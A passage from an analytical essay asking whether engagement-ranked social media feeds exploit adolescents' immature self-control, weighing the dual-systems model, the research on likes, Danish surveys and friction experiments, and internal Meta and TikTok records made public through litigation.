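The spread of scores, shown in brackets in the table, matters as much as the averages. On the Stroop task, 12- and 13-year-olds scored about 4 percentage points below adults in their late twenties, but the standard deviation among the 12- and 13-year-olds was 12.5 points, so many of them must have scored higher than many of the adults. *Beyond stereotypes of adolescent risk taking* (Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite, 2017) makes the same point about working memory, reporting that in a large imaging study of people aged 8 to 22, differences between individuals were much larger than differences due to age.

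In the planning column, children rated themselves no better at 16 or 17 than at 10 or 11, although their test scores improved throughout those years. *An Evaluation of Dual Systems Theories of Adolescent Delinquency* followed the same young people over time and found that their average self-regulation, on a scale from 2 to 8, fell from 6.05 at age 11 to 5.26 at 15, then recovered only to 5.61 at 20. Perhaps teenagers' everyday behaviour gets worse while their capacity improves, because a 15-year-old has more freedom and more temptations than an 11-year-old. They may also judge themselves more harshly as they get older. Either way, the steady improvement in laboratory tests is a poor guide to how well teenagers feel they are managing.

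### The dual-systems account

The best-known explanation of teenage recklessness is the dual-systems account, which Strang, Chein and Steinberg (2013) defend in *The value of the dual systems model of adolescent risk-taking*. One brain system processes rewards and emotions, mainly in the ventral striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Another controls behaviour, mainly through the lateral prefrontal, parietal and anterior cingulate cortices. The reward system becomes easily aroused in adolescence, while the control system is still maturing, so for some years teenagers have strong urges and a limited ability to restrain them.

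Critics of feeds can easily use this account, because a feed offers one small reward after another to someone with weak self-control. *The Impact of Smartphone Use on Brain Function in Adolescence* (Marks, Berthelot and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 studies, still presents the account as established background.

Steinberg and colleagues measured sensation seeking with a questionnaire, a card game and a driving game in which players chose whether to run yellow lights. The combined score rose through adolescence, peaked at 19 and then fell. When each country was analysed separately, the same pattern appeared in seven of the 11. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which areas that process reward responded more strongly in adolescents than in children or adults.

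The peak in sensation seeking is modest, though, and comes late. Self-ratings rose by about 6 points between the ages of 10 and 21, on a scale where people of the same age typically differed by 28. At 10 or 11, when control was furthest from its adult level, children rated themselves no more sensation-seeking than adults in their late twenties did, and at 12 or 13 only slightly more. If the trouble comes from a gap between urges and control, these figures don't show that unusually strong urges widen that gap in early adolescence.

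### What the critics object to

Risk taking does not decline steadily as self-control develops. Johnston and colleagues point out that it often remains greater among young adults whose control is fully developed, which a simple imbalance can't explain.

Risk taking may also be a poor measure of self-control. *The Effect of Pubertal Status on Self‐Regulation of Behavior and Executive Functions*, a systematic review, warns against automatically treating drinking or sex as failures of self-control, because adolescents may choose these things deliberately and go to great lengths to get them. For example, a 16-year-old who spends a week arranging to get into a nightclub is planning ahead for something she wants, so by her own standard she has no self-control problem.

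Romer and colleagues argue that the account runs together three tendencies that develop differently:

- Sensation seeking peaks in the teens, but it goes with better working memory, not worse.
- Impulsive action, or acting without thinking, also peaks in adolescence and goes with worse working memory.
- Impulsive choice, the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later, declines slowly from childhood onwards, with no teenage peak.

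The distinction matters for feeds because staying up to watch videos looks more like impulsive choice than thrill-seeking, since the viewer takes half an hour of pleasure now and is tired tomorrow. If so, nine-year-olds should find it harder to stop than 15-year-olds do, with no special danger in the teenage years. But letting the next video play because it has already started is closer to impulsive action, for which a teenage peak is plausible. Nobody has established which tendency matters more when a child is scrolling.

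The findings about the brain are also weaker than popular accounts suggest. The claim that the brain is immature until 25 rests on evidence that the prefrontal cortex keeps losing grey matter and gaining insulation around its nerve fibres into adulthood. Romer and colleagues reply that some of the loss may be pruning, in which experience removes unused connections. The loss would then partly reflect what teenagers have been learning, and would be a poor measure of their self-control. Crone and Dahl (2012), in *Understanding adolescence as a period of social–affective engagement and goal flexibility*, conclude that imaging studies do not support a simple model of frontal immaturity. Pfeifer and Allen (2012) likewise describe the dual-systems model as intuitive but inconsistent with recent evidence.

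The most important objection for feeds is that laboratory tasks reveal little about everyday self-control. In Steinberg and colleagues' data, self-rated planning correlated at only 0.04 with Stroop scores and 0.08 with thinking time on the Tower of London. Even the larger correlation accounts for less than 1% of the variation. The planning questionnaire had only six true-or-false items and was not very reliable, which would lower the correlations, and people may be bad judges of their own planning. However, the two tasks correlated at only 0.07 even with each other. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues found a higher average correlation of 0.26 among their tests, but that figure compares tests only with other tests, not with everyday self-control.

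This is less surprising given what the tasks involve. In the flanker task, a child ignores some arrows for a few minutes because an adult has asked her to. She doesn't have to leave anything she is enjoying, and nobody measures whether she can stop at a time she chose herself. The tests give good evidence that an ability matures between the ages of 10 and 20, but they don't measure how much longer a 13-year-old will spend on a feed because hers hasn't matured yet.

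### The defenders' modified version

Defenders of the dual-systems account have made some concessions to critics. Steinberg and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that it oversimplifies the brain, and describe sensation seeking and self-regulation as broad categories useful for organising research. Van den Bos and Eppinger, commenting on a review that reaffirms the account, also treat it as a heuristic model.

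The modified version gives more weight to circumstances. Steinberg and colleagues suggest that self-regulation may reach adult levels at around 15 in calm conditions, but not until the mid-twenties when a task is demanding or emotionally arousing. They also note that risky behaviour varies a great deal between countries whose teenagers have similar tendencies, so a teenager's surroundings must strongly affect what she does. This helps the model account for risk-taking by young adults, since a 20-year-old with a car and no curfew may take more risks than a 15-year-old simply because he has more opportunity.

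The modified account is more plausible than the original, but it predicts less about any particular temptation. To apply it to a feed, we have to know whether scrolling in bed counts as calm or arousing. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues deliberately used emotionally neutral tests, so their results don't answer this. Watching strangers cook may be fairly calm, but waiting to see how classmates respond to a photograph probably isn't.

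### Sensitivity to likes

Adolescents may respond more strongly than adults to approval from other people, and likes are a form of approval they can count. *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* (da Silva Pinho, Céspedes Izquierdo and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier brain imaging studies in which young people showed heightened activity in the ventral striatum and prefrontal cortex when other people accepted them. Studies of exclusion and rejection found related activity in areas including the amygdala and the anterior cingulate cortex. These findings help to explain why likes are pleasant, but they don't show how hard it is to stop using the phone.

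Da Silva Pinho and colleagues therefore looked at behaviour. They analysed more than 1.6 million Instagram posts from 7,718 users with estimated ages of 13 to 19 and 8,895 users in their thirties. They then fitted a model to each user's record.

1. The user posts something and receives some likes.
2. The model compares the likes with what the user has come to expect, allowing for the effort of posting.
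3. If the result is better than expected, the model predicts that the next post will come sooner. If it is worse, the model predicts a longer wait.
4. A number called the learning rate determines how far each surprise shifts the prediction.

A user with a high learning rate posts more often after a post gets many likes and less often after one gets few, while a user with a rate of zero ignores likes. The teenagers' average rate was 44% higher than the adults'. The estimated effort of posting did not differ between the groups, so the teenagers weren't simply better at using the app.

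The 44% gap is small compared with the wide variation in learning rates within each group, amounting to 0.08 standard deviations. If the rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen teenager would have a higher rate than a randomly chosen adult about 52% of the time. The true gap may be wider, because the model estimates individual learning rates poorly. In simulations, its estimates correlated at only 0.18 with the true values, and such noise makes differences between groups look smaller.

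The teenagers were more sensitive to likes than the adults and received about twice as many per post, but they posted less often, every 2.2 days on average compared with every 1.3 days. A higher learning rate also means that a teenager who gets few likes should lose interest faster than an adult would. Da Silva Pinho and colleagues add that teenagers' online audiences may overlap more with the people they see every day, which would give anyone a reason to care more about likes. The posts date from 2014 and 2015, before Instagram began ranking its feed, so they provide no evidence about the effects of ranking.

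In an experiment, the researchers asked 92 people aged 16 to 20 and 102 people aged 30 to 40 to use a simulated app for 14 minutes, scrolling through memes and choosing some to post. Everyone had the same audience of 40 people, who had rated the memes beforehand. For the first seven minutes, participants could choose only from memes with 28 to 34 likes, and for the next seven only from memes with 6 to 18. They rated their mood from 1 to 100 before, between and after the two halves.

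When the likes dropped, the younger group's mood fell by about 6 points and the older group's by about 3. By the end, the younger group felt 5 points worse than at the start, while the older group felt 1 point better. These differences are only just statistically significant. Everyone had the popular memes first, so the younger group's mood may have fallen further partly because they got bored sooner. The drop in likes did not affect the two groups' posting speed differently, so the experiment did not reproduce the pattern from Instagram.

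Da Silva Pinho and colleagues also scanned the brains of Instagram users aged 18 to 24. The volume of several regions involved in processing feedback, including the amygdala, helped to predict a person's learning rate. The analysis was exploratory and included no younger teenagers or older adults, so it can't show that an immature brain makes people sensitive to likes.

*An effort-based social feedback paradigm reveals aversion to popularity* adapted a test of how hard people will work for money to the links they choose in a social network, and it also found increased motivation in adolescents. Together, these studies make it likely that teenagers care somewhat more than adults about feedback from others. But this bears mainly on posting and checking for responses, since a teenager who is only watching strangers' videos receives no likes for it.

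### Young children, early teens and older teens

Children's capacities differ greatly with age, and some of the largest changes come before school age. In a common test, children sort cards by one rule, such as colour, then have to switch to another, such as shape. *Probing the Neural Systems Underlying Flexible Dimensional Attention* reports that most 3-year-olds fail to switch, while most 4-year-olds have little difficulty. By the age of eight, the youngest age in the data of Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, children can do much more, but they remain well below adults on almost every measure. If limited ability to stop were all that mattered, the critics' case would be strongest for primary-school children, but these are also the children whose evenings parents control most closely.

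Children's test performance improves fastest in early adolescence, from about 10 to 15, when a child's abilities may also be most uneven. *Developmental Changes in the Structure of Executive Function*, which followed Chinese adolescents, found that inhibition, switching between tasks and updating working memory were three separate abilities from 11 until about 15, when the first two merged. Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues found instead that a single general ability accounted for about three quarters of the age differences on a typical measure. On either view, a 12-year-old's self-control is still some years from its adult level. Many British children get their own phone at about 11, soon after early adolescence begins. There is therefore good evidence that children of this age have, on average, less general self-control than adults, but it does not yet include measurements of children trying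 to stop using a feed.

The claim that feeds exploit limited self-control is much weaker for 16- and 17-year-olds. They score close to adults on neutral tests, and Romer and colleagues note that many perform at an adult level on tasks that require holding back a response. They differ from adults in having a stronger taste for novelty and perhaps a stronger reaction to other people's approval, and the experiment on likes included nobody younger than 16. A company might profit from those traits, but that would be different from exploiting an inability to stop.

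Age is also a poor guide to who may be most at risk. Romer and colleagues describe a minority of young people whose poor self-control appears early in childhood and lasts well into adulthood. An impulsive 17-year-old may have more in common with an impulsive 30-year-old than with most of her classmates, and waiting until she is 18 will do little to help her.

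## Whether feeds hold children with weaker self-control more strongly

The charge of exploitation depends heavily on the claim that children spend more unwanted time on feeds because their self-control is weak, and the evidence for this claim is limited. Ranking raises adults' use of a feed, and 12-year-olds have less self-control than adults on average, but these two facts don't establish the claim.

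### The experiment that would test it

Researchers could test this directly by repeating the trial of ranking on teenagers proposed earlier, but measuring each teenager's self-control first. They would count any minutes she watched beyond her own plan for the evening as unwanted. The results might look like these invented ones.

| | Unwanted minutes, engagement-ranked feed | Unwanted minutes, other feed | Added by the ranking |
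|---|---|---|---|
| Weak self-control | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Strong self-control | 25 | 15 | 10 |

In this example, teenagers with weak self-control overrun by more than the others on either feed. That alone would be little evidence about ranking, since they might overrun with comics too. The critics' argument depends on the last column, which shows that the ranking adds 20 more unwanted minutes for teenagers with weak self-control than for the others. If it added the same number of minutes for everyone, this step of their argument would fail.

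Such a trial would have to be large. If the researchers split their sample in half by self-control, each half gives a less precise estimate of what the ranking adds, and subtracting one estimate from the other reduces precision further. The margin of error on the difference is twice the margin on the average effect. Detecting a difference as big as the average effect therefore takes four times as many teenagers as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half as big takes sixteen times as many.

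None of the ranking trials described earlier compared the effects of ranking on children with weak and strong self-control. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from surveys, a study of distress, and an experiment that changed how teenagers open their apps.

### Who reports overuse

The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Young Consumers and Social Media* (2025) draws on a survey of 3,445 Danes aged 8 to 25. Respondents named their favourite app for chatting and their favourite for viewing content, and the authority asked them about one of the two, chosen at random. It calculated an overuse score from their answers about regret, difficulty logging off and staying longer than they would like. About 29% spent more time on the app than they would like, 21% found it hard to close, and 10% regretted the time often or always.

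People whose self-control was 1 SD higher reported 0.22 SD less overuse. The kind of app made a much bigger difference, with overuse 0.79 SD lower on chat apps than on content apps such as TikTok and Instagram. Each person answered about an app picked at random, so the gap can't be due to different sorts of people choosing different apps. It could be due to ranking, but it could also arise because chats end when friends go to bed, while there are always more videos to watch.

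If feeds exploit weak self-control, the gap in overuse between content apps and chat apps should be wider among people with less self-control. The authority's models allowed this gap to vary with age and gender, but not with self-control.

Even the simple link between self-control and overuse may be partly an artefact, because both measures come from the same person's answers. A teenager who thinks of herself as weak-willed will probably report both low self-control and overuse. Fear of missing out and a sense of obligation to friends also had a somewhat stronger link with overuse than self-control did, at 0.30 SD.

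The survey also gives a rough comparison by age. The average overuse score, out of 5, was 2.34 at ages 8 to 12, 2.48 at 13 to 17 and 2.42 at 18 to 25. These differences are very small compared with the standard deviation of 0.98. The youngest children reported the least overuse, although they should report the most if immature self-control were its main cause. Their parents may stop them before they exceed their own limits, and they may be less likely to notice when they exceed them. People over 25 might also report less overuse than any of these groups. Still, these results are evidence against the idea that children exceed their own limits much more than young adults do.

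### Measuring compulsive use

Researchers usually measure compulsive use with questionnaires adapted from research on gambling and other addictions. The authority used the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which has one question about each of six signs of addiction. The table shows how many respondents reported each sign at least "often". The authority thought children under 11 were too young to answer the questions.

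| Sign | What the respondent reports | Often or more |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Spending a lot of time thinking about social media | 28% |
| Relapse | Trying to use it less | 27% |
| Mood modification | Using it to forget problems | 20% |
| Tolerance | Feeling a need to use it more | 16% |
| Withdrawal | Feeling unwell when unable to use it | 10% |
| Conflict | Disruption to schoolwork | 6% |

Each answer scores from 1 to 5, and the authority counts a total of 18 or more as moderate to severe addiction. A girl who picks the middle option for all six questions scores 18, so the label covers some fairly mild cases. Two to three times as many teenage girls as boys reached this threshold. Social media addiction is not an officially recognised disorder.

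The scale also measures more than failures of self-control. A boy who watches comedy clips to forget a bad day gets a higher score, even though he may be doing exactly what he planned. Other items cover struggling to cut down, which is both a sign of compulsive use and a typical failure of self-control, so addiction and self-control scores are bound to be related to some extent. In the Danish survey, adolescents and young adults with self-control 1 SD higher had addiction scores 0.41 SD lower on average. That link did not vary significantly with age, so weak self-control seems to matter about as much at 22 as at 13.

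Compulsive use can nevertheless be associated with harm when hours of use are not. In *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories*, published in the medical journal JAMA, Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed 4,285 American children from about the age of 10 and grouped them by how their answers to addiction questionnaires changed over several years. Nearly a third showed increasingly addictive use of social media or mobile phones from the age of 11. Children whose social media use became increasingly addictive had about twice the risk of suicidal behaviour compared with those whose scores stayed low. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict the outcomes.

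This makes difficulty stopping a better warning sign than time spent. But becoming depressed may itself cause a child to lose control of her phone use. The study also didn't assign children to different feeds or group them by how much self-control they had at the start.

### Inhibitory control and distress

Johnston and colleagues measured adolescents' self-control with a laboratory test instead of asking them to judge it themselves. They analysed data on 2,493 participants in the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) Study, a long-running American project. At 13 or 14, the adolescents reported their hours on social media and video games and took the flanker task, which uses rows of arrows to test inhibitory control. Their parents completed a checklist of internalising problems, meaning anxiety, low mood, withdrawal and physical complaints such as headaches.

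More social media use was associated with more internalising problems, and the association was about twice as strong among adolescents with weaker inhibitory control as among those with stronger control. An extra standard deviation (SD) of use was associated with 0.162 SD more problems among adolescents who scored 1 SD below average on the inhibitory control test, compared with 0.077 SD more among those who scored 1 SD above average. These figures are adjusted for sex, race and ethnicity, and household income.

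Johnston and colleagues looked at how time on social media relates to distress, so their result isn't evidence that feeds hold impulsive adolescents for longer. They suggest that social media constantly prompts comparison with other people, and that adolescents with weaker inhibitory control find it harder to stop dwelling on the comparison. This explanation doesn't require weak control to increase the time spent. If two girls each watched for an hour, as planned, the one with weaker control could still come away more upset. The video game results support this explanation, because inhibitory control made no difference to the link between gaming and distress. Games can be hard to put down too, but they involve less comparison with classmates.

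Johnston and colleagues report that the link between use and distress was stronger in adolescents with poorer control, but the direction of this finding depends on how the flanker task was scored. The reported interaction is −0.042, meaning that the link falls by 0.042 for each 1 SD rise in the control score. A higher raw score on the task means poorer control, so with raw scores the link would be weaker in adolescents with poorer control. According to a note under the results, however, the score was reversed so that higher means better. The numbers fit the reversed scoring, since a 2 SD rise lowers the link by 0.084, from 0.162 to 0.078. The reversal is missing from the description of the methods, so the finding depends on the note being right.

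The statistical evidence is also modest. Johnston and colleagues tested four interactions, covering two kinds of media and two kinds of problem, and only this one was significant. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real difference. A common correction for running four tests lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. The article gives a p-value of 0.014 for this result in the text but 0.009 in a table, so the result meets the corrected threshold only if the table's figure is correct.

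Johnston and colleagues kept about a fifth of the original 11,868 participants, after excluding those with missing data, implausible hours or extreme scores. Those who remained came from richer families, had used less social media at 11 or 12, and had shown fewer problems at that age. The link might be stronger among the adolescents who were excluded.

### Which comes first

Heavy use might also weaken self-control. Johnston and colleagues raise this possibility but couldn't test it, because ABCD had given the flanker task to different participants at 11 to 12 and at 13 to 14, except for 12 who took it at both ages.

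To separate the two directions, researchers need to measure the same children repeatedly. If weak self-control leads to heavier use, children who do badly on the test at 11 should increase their use more than their classmates over the next two years. If heavy use weakens self-control, the heaviest users at 11 should improve less on the test by 13. Both could be true, since an impulsive child might scroll late and then do worse on the test because she is tired. Poor sleep or trouble at home could also cause both heavy use and weak self-control without either affecting the other.

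Such studies have plenty of change to explain, since social media use at 11 or 12 accounted for only 13% of the variation in use two years later among Johnston and colleagues' participants. But few studies have the right design. Of the 104 studies of smartphones and adolescents that Marks and colleagues reviewed, 59 took measurements at a single time, 16 were longitudinal surveys and 7 were randomised trials. Only 14 dealt with executive function, and Marks and colleagues call for more research into cause and effect.

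### Six weeks of friction

An experiment can avoid the problem of direction by measuring self-control first and then changing something. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) reports such an experiment with 269 Danish iPhone users aged 13 to 17. For two weeks, an app called one sec recorded when they opened and closed their social media apps. For the next four weeks, it added friction of a kind chosen at random:

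- The reflection group (87 teenagers) had to say, at every fifth opening, why they wanted the app and how they felt.
- The planning group (89) had to say, at every opening, how long they meant to stay. When the time was up, the app reminded them, and they had to do a small task, such as tracing a pattern, to get more.
- The waiting group (93) had to take a breath and wait six seconds at every opening, then confirm that they still wanted to go in.

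Daily use averaged 3 hours 19 minutes overall before the prompts began. It then fell by 30.8% in the planning group and 36.1% in the waiting group. *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence*, a preprint on the same experiment, reports slightly larger falls of 33.8% and 38.0%. Both accounts report no significant change in the reflection group.

Every group received prompts, so the experiment can't show how use would have changed without them. The authority's percentages compare each group with its own first two weeks, so they include a fall of about 7% that also occurred in the reflection group. That fall could be due to the prompts, the season or being in a study. Removing it leaves falls of about 26% for planning and 31% for waiting. These are better estimates of what those prompts achieved beyond occasional reflection, and they are still large for such small obstacles.

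Before the experiment, the teenagers also completed a self-control questionnaire, so the authority could compare how much the prompts changed use among those with low and high scores.

| Prompt | Fall in use, low self-control | Fall in use, average self-control | Fall in use, high self-control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 36.1% | 30.6% | 24.5% |
| Waiting | 32.3% | 35.8% | 39.1% |

(A sentence in the authority's summary gives the waiting result the other way round, but the detailed analysis and the rest of the summary agree with the table.)

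The planning result is roughly what the critics would predict. If teenagers with weak self-control lose more unwanted time, a tool that helps them keep to a plan should reduce their use the most. However, if feeds simply had a stronger hold on these teenagers, we might expect any interruption to help them more, but waiting helped them less.

One possible explanation is the timing of the prompts. The six-second wait comes only before the app opens. A teenager with strong self-control may use it to reconsider, while another just sits through it. The planning prompt also returns during the session when the chosen time runs out, which is when a teenager who meant to watch for ten minutes needs help. One participant in the planning group told the authority, "I often find it hard to close social media once I'm there". If this explanation is right, weak self-control matters most once a teenager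 is already watching, which would support the critics.

But it's an explanation devised after seeing the results of one fairly small experiment. The statistical tests for both patterns look strong partly because they use weeks of daily records, but the comparison is between groups of about 90 teenagers each. The authority also smoothed the records over three days, so neighbouring days share much of the same data. Another trial could easily find smaller differences or none.

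### Habit or ranking

The group that had to wait six seconds opened social media apps 59% less often. Someone who gives up over such a short delay can't have wanted the app very much at that moment, which suggests that many openings were automatic.

Sessions became 40% longer on average, which could happen without anyone scrolling for longer at a time. Suppose a boy opens TikTok ten times a day, eight times for 1 minute and twice for 20 minutes. His total is 48 minutes and his average session is 4.8 minutes. If the delay prevents six of the short visits, his total falls only to 42 minutes, while his average session rises to 10.5 minutes. A delay on opening the app can therefore prevent many short visits without shortening the long sessions that critics worry about most. In this experiment, though, it must have cut more than short visits, because total time fell by about a third.

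None of this measures the effect of ranking, because every group kept the same feeds throughout. The prompts also reduced use of Snapchat, which these teenagers opened often and briefly. Planning cut TikTok use by 39% and Snapchat use by 37%, and waiting cut them by 42% and 40%. If ranking were the main reason that teenagers opened apps without meaning to, we might expect a clear difference between TikTok, which is built around ranked videos, and Snapchat, which people use largely for messages. A habit of reaching for the phone explains the similarity better. Ranking may still help to create that habit by making visits rewarding.

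It is also unclear how much of the social media time the teenagers cut was unwanted. Satisfaction with social media did not fall in any group, which suggests that they gave up little they valued. But their sense of self-control did not improve, and only the waiting group reported less overuse afterwards, even though the planning group had cut its use by almost a third. Only 208 of the 269 teenagers answered the final survey, so the study could have missed small changes.

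The night-time results are more relevant to the case of the girl in bed. The gap between a teenager's last use in the evening and first use the next morning grew by about 16 minutes in the planning group and 15 in the waiting group. The authority calls this gap "potential sleep" because nobody measured whether the teenagers were asleep. The teenagers could also have switched to a laptop or tablet, or to an app they hadn't connected to the tracker.

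The participants were volunteers, 70% of them girls, who received a gift card worth 400 kroner (about €54) for finishing. The experiment lasted only four weeks after the prompts began. *Smartphone and Social Media Interventions* (Yap, Fokas and colleagues, 2025), a review of 70 programmes and tools for young people, found that researchers rarely follow participants beyond six months, and that the effects often fade when they do.

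In the two weeks before the prompts, the 13-year-olds' sessions lasted 4 minutes 55 seconds on average, against 2 minutes 56 seconds for the 17-year-olds. The younger group also spent longer on TikTok, 142 minutes a day against 108. Both differences are consistent with younger teenagers finding it harder to stop. But the 17-year-olds opened Snapchat three times as often, and frequent short chats would bring down their average session length. They also spent 80 more minutes a day on social media in total.

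### What adolescents say about control

Interviews can show what adolescents mean when they say they lack control, but not whether self-control changes the effect of a feed. *A Seat at The Table* (Nyhan, Doherty and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 87 Irish students aged 15 to 18. Some described opening apps from "muscle memory". One 16-year-old girl said that she liked personalised content, but "sometimes it's too good and I end up scrolling for ages". Accurate recommendations seem to be both why she values the feed and why she stays too long.

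The researchers' first scenario, which described opening an app to watch a single video and losing up to an hour, helped lead the students to this subject. The schools also excused students with significant cognitive or mental health needs, who may have included some of those with the most trouble stopping.

Many of the adolescents whom the University of Bristol researchers interviewed understood how recommendations worked but felt unable to change them. They complained that the "Not interested" button had limited effect, that upsetting material came back after a while, and that a comment disagreeing with a post could bring more posts like it. This lack of control is different from weak self-control, because a person with excellent self-control could close the app when she meant to and still dislike what it had shown her.

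Yap and colleagues similarly write that many young people with fairly strong self-control struggle with their social media use, which they attribute partly to designs that capture attention. If they are right, a wide range of adolescents may spend more time on feeds than they want to, not only those with weak self-control.

Nyhan and colleagues go further and warn against explaining teenagers' use mainly by addiction or poor self-control. In their view, the students accepted some distress and lost time in return for friends, jokes and information. This probably describes much of what the students did, but it doesn't explain everything they asked for. Many said they already used the time limits built into their phones, much as the adults in *Digital Addiction* set limits for themselves. They complained that these were too easy to get around, and one 17-year-old boy wanted a "non-negotiable"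 timer that would close the app.

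## What company records, courts and regulators have established

Social media companies hold much of the evidence that outside researchers lack. They know how their systems rank posts for a 13-year-old, they can run randomised trials on millions of people, and their staff write down what they think the results mean. Lawsuits have made some of these records public. In 2026 two American juries, a judge and the European Commission drew conclusions about the companies' conduct, but none had to decide whether feeds cause more unwanted use among children because children have less self-control.

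### Meta's records on teenagers

The best public source on Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, is the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In it, Judge Bryan Biedscheid quotes internal records that the state and the company put into evidence, four of which are relevant to self-control.

| Record | Kind of record | Main point |
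|---|---|---|
| Report on app features, 2018 | Staff assessment | Autoplay, endless scroll and low-value notifications are "addictive-like" |
| "Teen Fundamentals", May 2020 | Summary of neuroscience and nearly 80 of Meta's own studies | The part of the brain that handles judgement and planning is still maturing in teenagers |
| "Late Night Use", August 2022 | Analysis of behaviour over one week | 18.3% of teenagers on Instagram show behaviour associated with problematic use, and 7.4% use it at hours that probably displace sleep |
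| "Youth Well-being", June 2023 | Research presentation | Younger users perceive the most interference with their lives |

"Teen Fundamentals", an internal Meta presentation, comes closest to the critics' claim. Meta's researchers wrote that emotion, novelty and reward drive teenagers' behaviour, and that this makes them very vulnerable "in the absence of a mature frontal cortex to help impose limits". A diagram showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions, and then to less time spent. So by 2020 some people at Meta believed that teenagers were bad at limiting themselves and that notifications increased their use.

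That is good evidence of what they believed, but much weaker evidence that they were right. The presentation describes the teenage brain as "about 80% mature", a figure with no clear meaning for self-control. Its explanation also resembles the dual-systems account, which psychologists still dispute. Much of the presentation summarises other research, so treating it as independent confirmation would partly count the same studies twice.

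"Late Night Use", one of Meta's own exhibits, contains actual measurements. Either side can cite it, because more than four in five teenagers showed no sign of problematic use, but 7.4% of Instagram's teenage users is still a very large number of children. The analysts inferred the problem from patterns of behaviour, which can't show whether a teenager online at two in the morning had meant to be asleep.

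The line about interference compares ages, which few outside studies do. The Danish survey described earlier found almost no difference in overuse between children, teenagers and young adults. Meta's researchers apparently did find a difference, but the judgment quotes only one sentence from them and gives no figures, so the difference might be large or trivial.

The 2023 presentation also includes the sentence "Teen ranking is especially driven by engagement terms." This may matter more than any of these, because it is the most direct evidence in the judgment of how a feed weighs a minor's behaviour. It suggests that predicted engagement counts for more in teenagers' feeds than in adults', but it doesn't give the weights or the reason for the difference, which could be a deliberate choice or a side effect of having less other information about teenagers.

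Arvind Narayanan, who testified as an expert on social media algorithms, said that Meta could change its ranking by asking users more often what they value, relying less on signals from impulsive behaviour, and measuring value over the long run instead of in the very short experiments he found were common there. If he is right, Meta could have reduced the time children spent on its feeds without wanting to, while keeping most of what they like. That is one of the conditions for exploitation set out earlier. But nobody has shown how much such a feed would reduce that unwanted time.

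Lawyers in a separate trial in Los Angeles showed jurors records about recruiting children. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes one: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep coming back to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is 13. These records show that Meta wanted young users and succeeded in keeping them, but not whether the children returned out of pleasure, habit or an inability to stop.

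Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the jury that safety had always been a priority and asked why people would keep using a product if they weren't having a good experience. But in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people keep opening an app that is worth having overall, even if they spend part of every session on videos they didn't want. Zuckerberg's argument also holds only for people who can foresee their own overuse, and 11-year-olds may not be able to.

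### Tests of time limits

TikTok introduced a prompt that appears after a teenager has used the app for 60 minutes in a day. In TikTok's own test of the prompt, average daily use fell from about 108.5 minutes to 107, or by 1.4%. NPR reported the result in October 2024 from passages of a Kentucky lawsuit that the state had not properly blacked out.

The prompts in the Danish experiment, by contrast, cut use by roughly 26% to 31%. The Danish teenagers had volunteered, which probably helped, but a gap this wide suggests that a tool's design matters a great deal. Teenagers who reached TikTok's limit could type a passcode and carry on. A fall of only 1.5 minutes might mean that they really wanted to keep watching, or that the prompt did little to help those who wanted to stop.

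The lawsuit also quoted a TikTok manager as writing that the goal was "not to reduce the time spent", and it alleged that the company judged the tool partly by whether press coverage improved public trust. Another internal document linked compulsive use with anxiety and lost sleep. TikTok replied that the quotations were misleading and that the documents were outdated and taken out of context. That objection is reasonable for the manager's remark, since one employee may not speak for the company, but it is weaker for the test, because a measured result doesn't depend on how someone worded it.

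TikTok has since acknowledged some of the risk in an assessment it published in 2025 under European law, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* The company accepts that recommender systems may contribute to extended use, which it lists among the possible harms to users aged 13 to 17. It rates the risks of online engagement as "Likely" and of medium-high severity, and says its safeguards reduce the overall risk from medium-high to medium.

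Isola finds little support for that last step. TikTok reports how many people use its tools, but not whether the tools work. It also cites the number of rule-breaking videos it has removed. But its main safeguard against repetitive feeds, which it calls dispersion, deals with videos that break no rule, so the number of removals doesn't measure whether dispersion works.

### Experiments on users

In 2020, Meta's researchers worked with the survey company Nielsen on an experiment called Project Mercury. Reuters described it in November 2025 from a court filing by American school districts suing the company. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project. According to the filing, it told staff that media coverage had tainted the result, though some of its researchers defended the finding. Meta says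 it stopped because the method was flawed.

The objection to the method is reasonable, since the participants knew they had quit and may have expected to feel better, and they quit for only one week. Researchers outside the company have since published larger trials of deactivation, so Project Mercury adds little to the evidence on the effect of quitting.

It is more relevant to the question of what Meta knew or should have known. If Meta doubted the unwelcome result, it could have run a better experiment, and few organisations were better placed to do so. Stopping the research makes it harder to argue that the company had no reason to look further, though it doesn't prove that Meta believed the result.

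*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to the report, TikTok had kept about 10% of its users as a control group that did not receive a change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included a 16-year-old boy who took his own life in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

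Companies routinely use control groups because they can't otherwise tell whether a change works. Nobody can know whether this change would have made a difference to the boy. But TikTok could compare the tenth of its users who didn't get the change with the rest, in a far larger trial than any university could run. The comparison would reveal little about self-control because the change dealt with upsetting content, but similar control groups for autoplay, notifications or time limits could reveal a great deal.

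Unlike outside studies, internal records can establish what a company measured, what its managers knew, and which alternatives they rejected and why. But they are biased in a way that published studies aren't, because lawyers choose a few sentences from a vast number of documents to help their side, and readers rarely see the analyses that found nothing. Companies may also do less research on harm if they learn that it ends up in court.

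### The Los Angeles verdict

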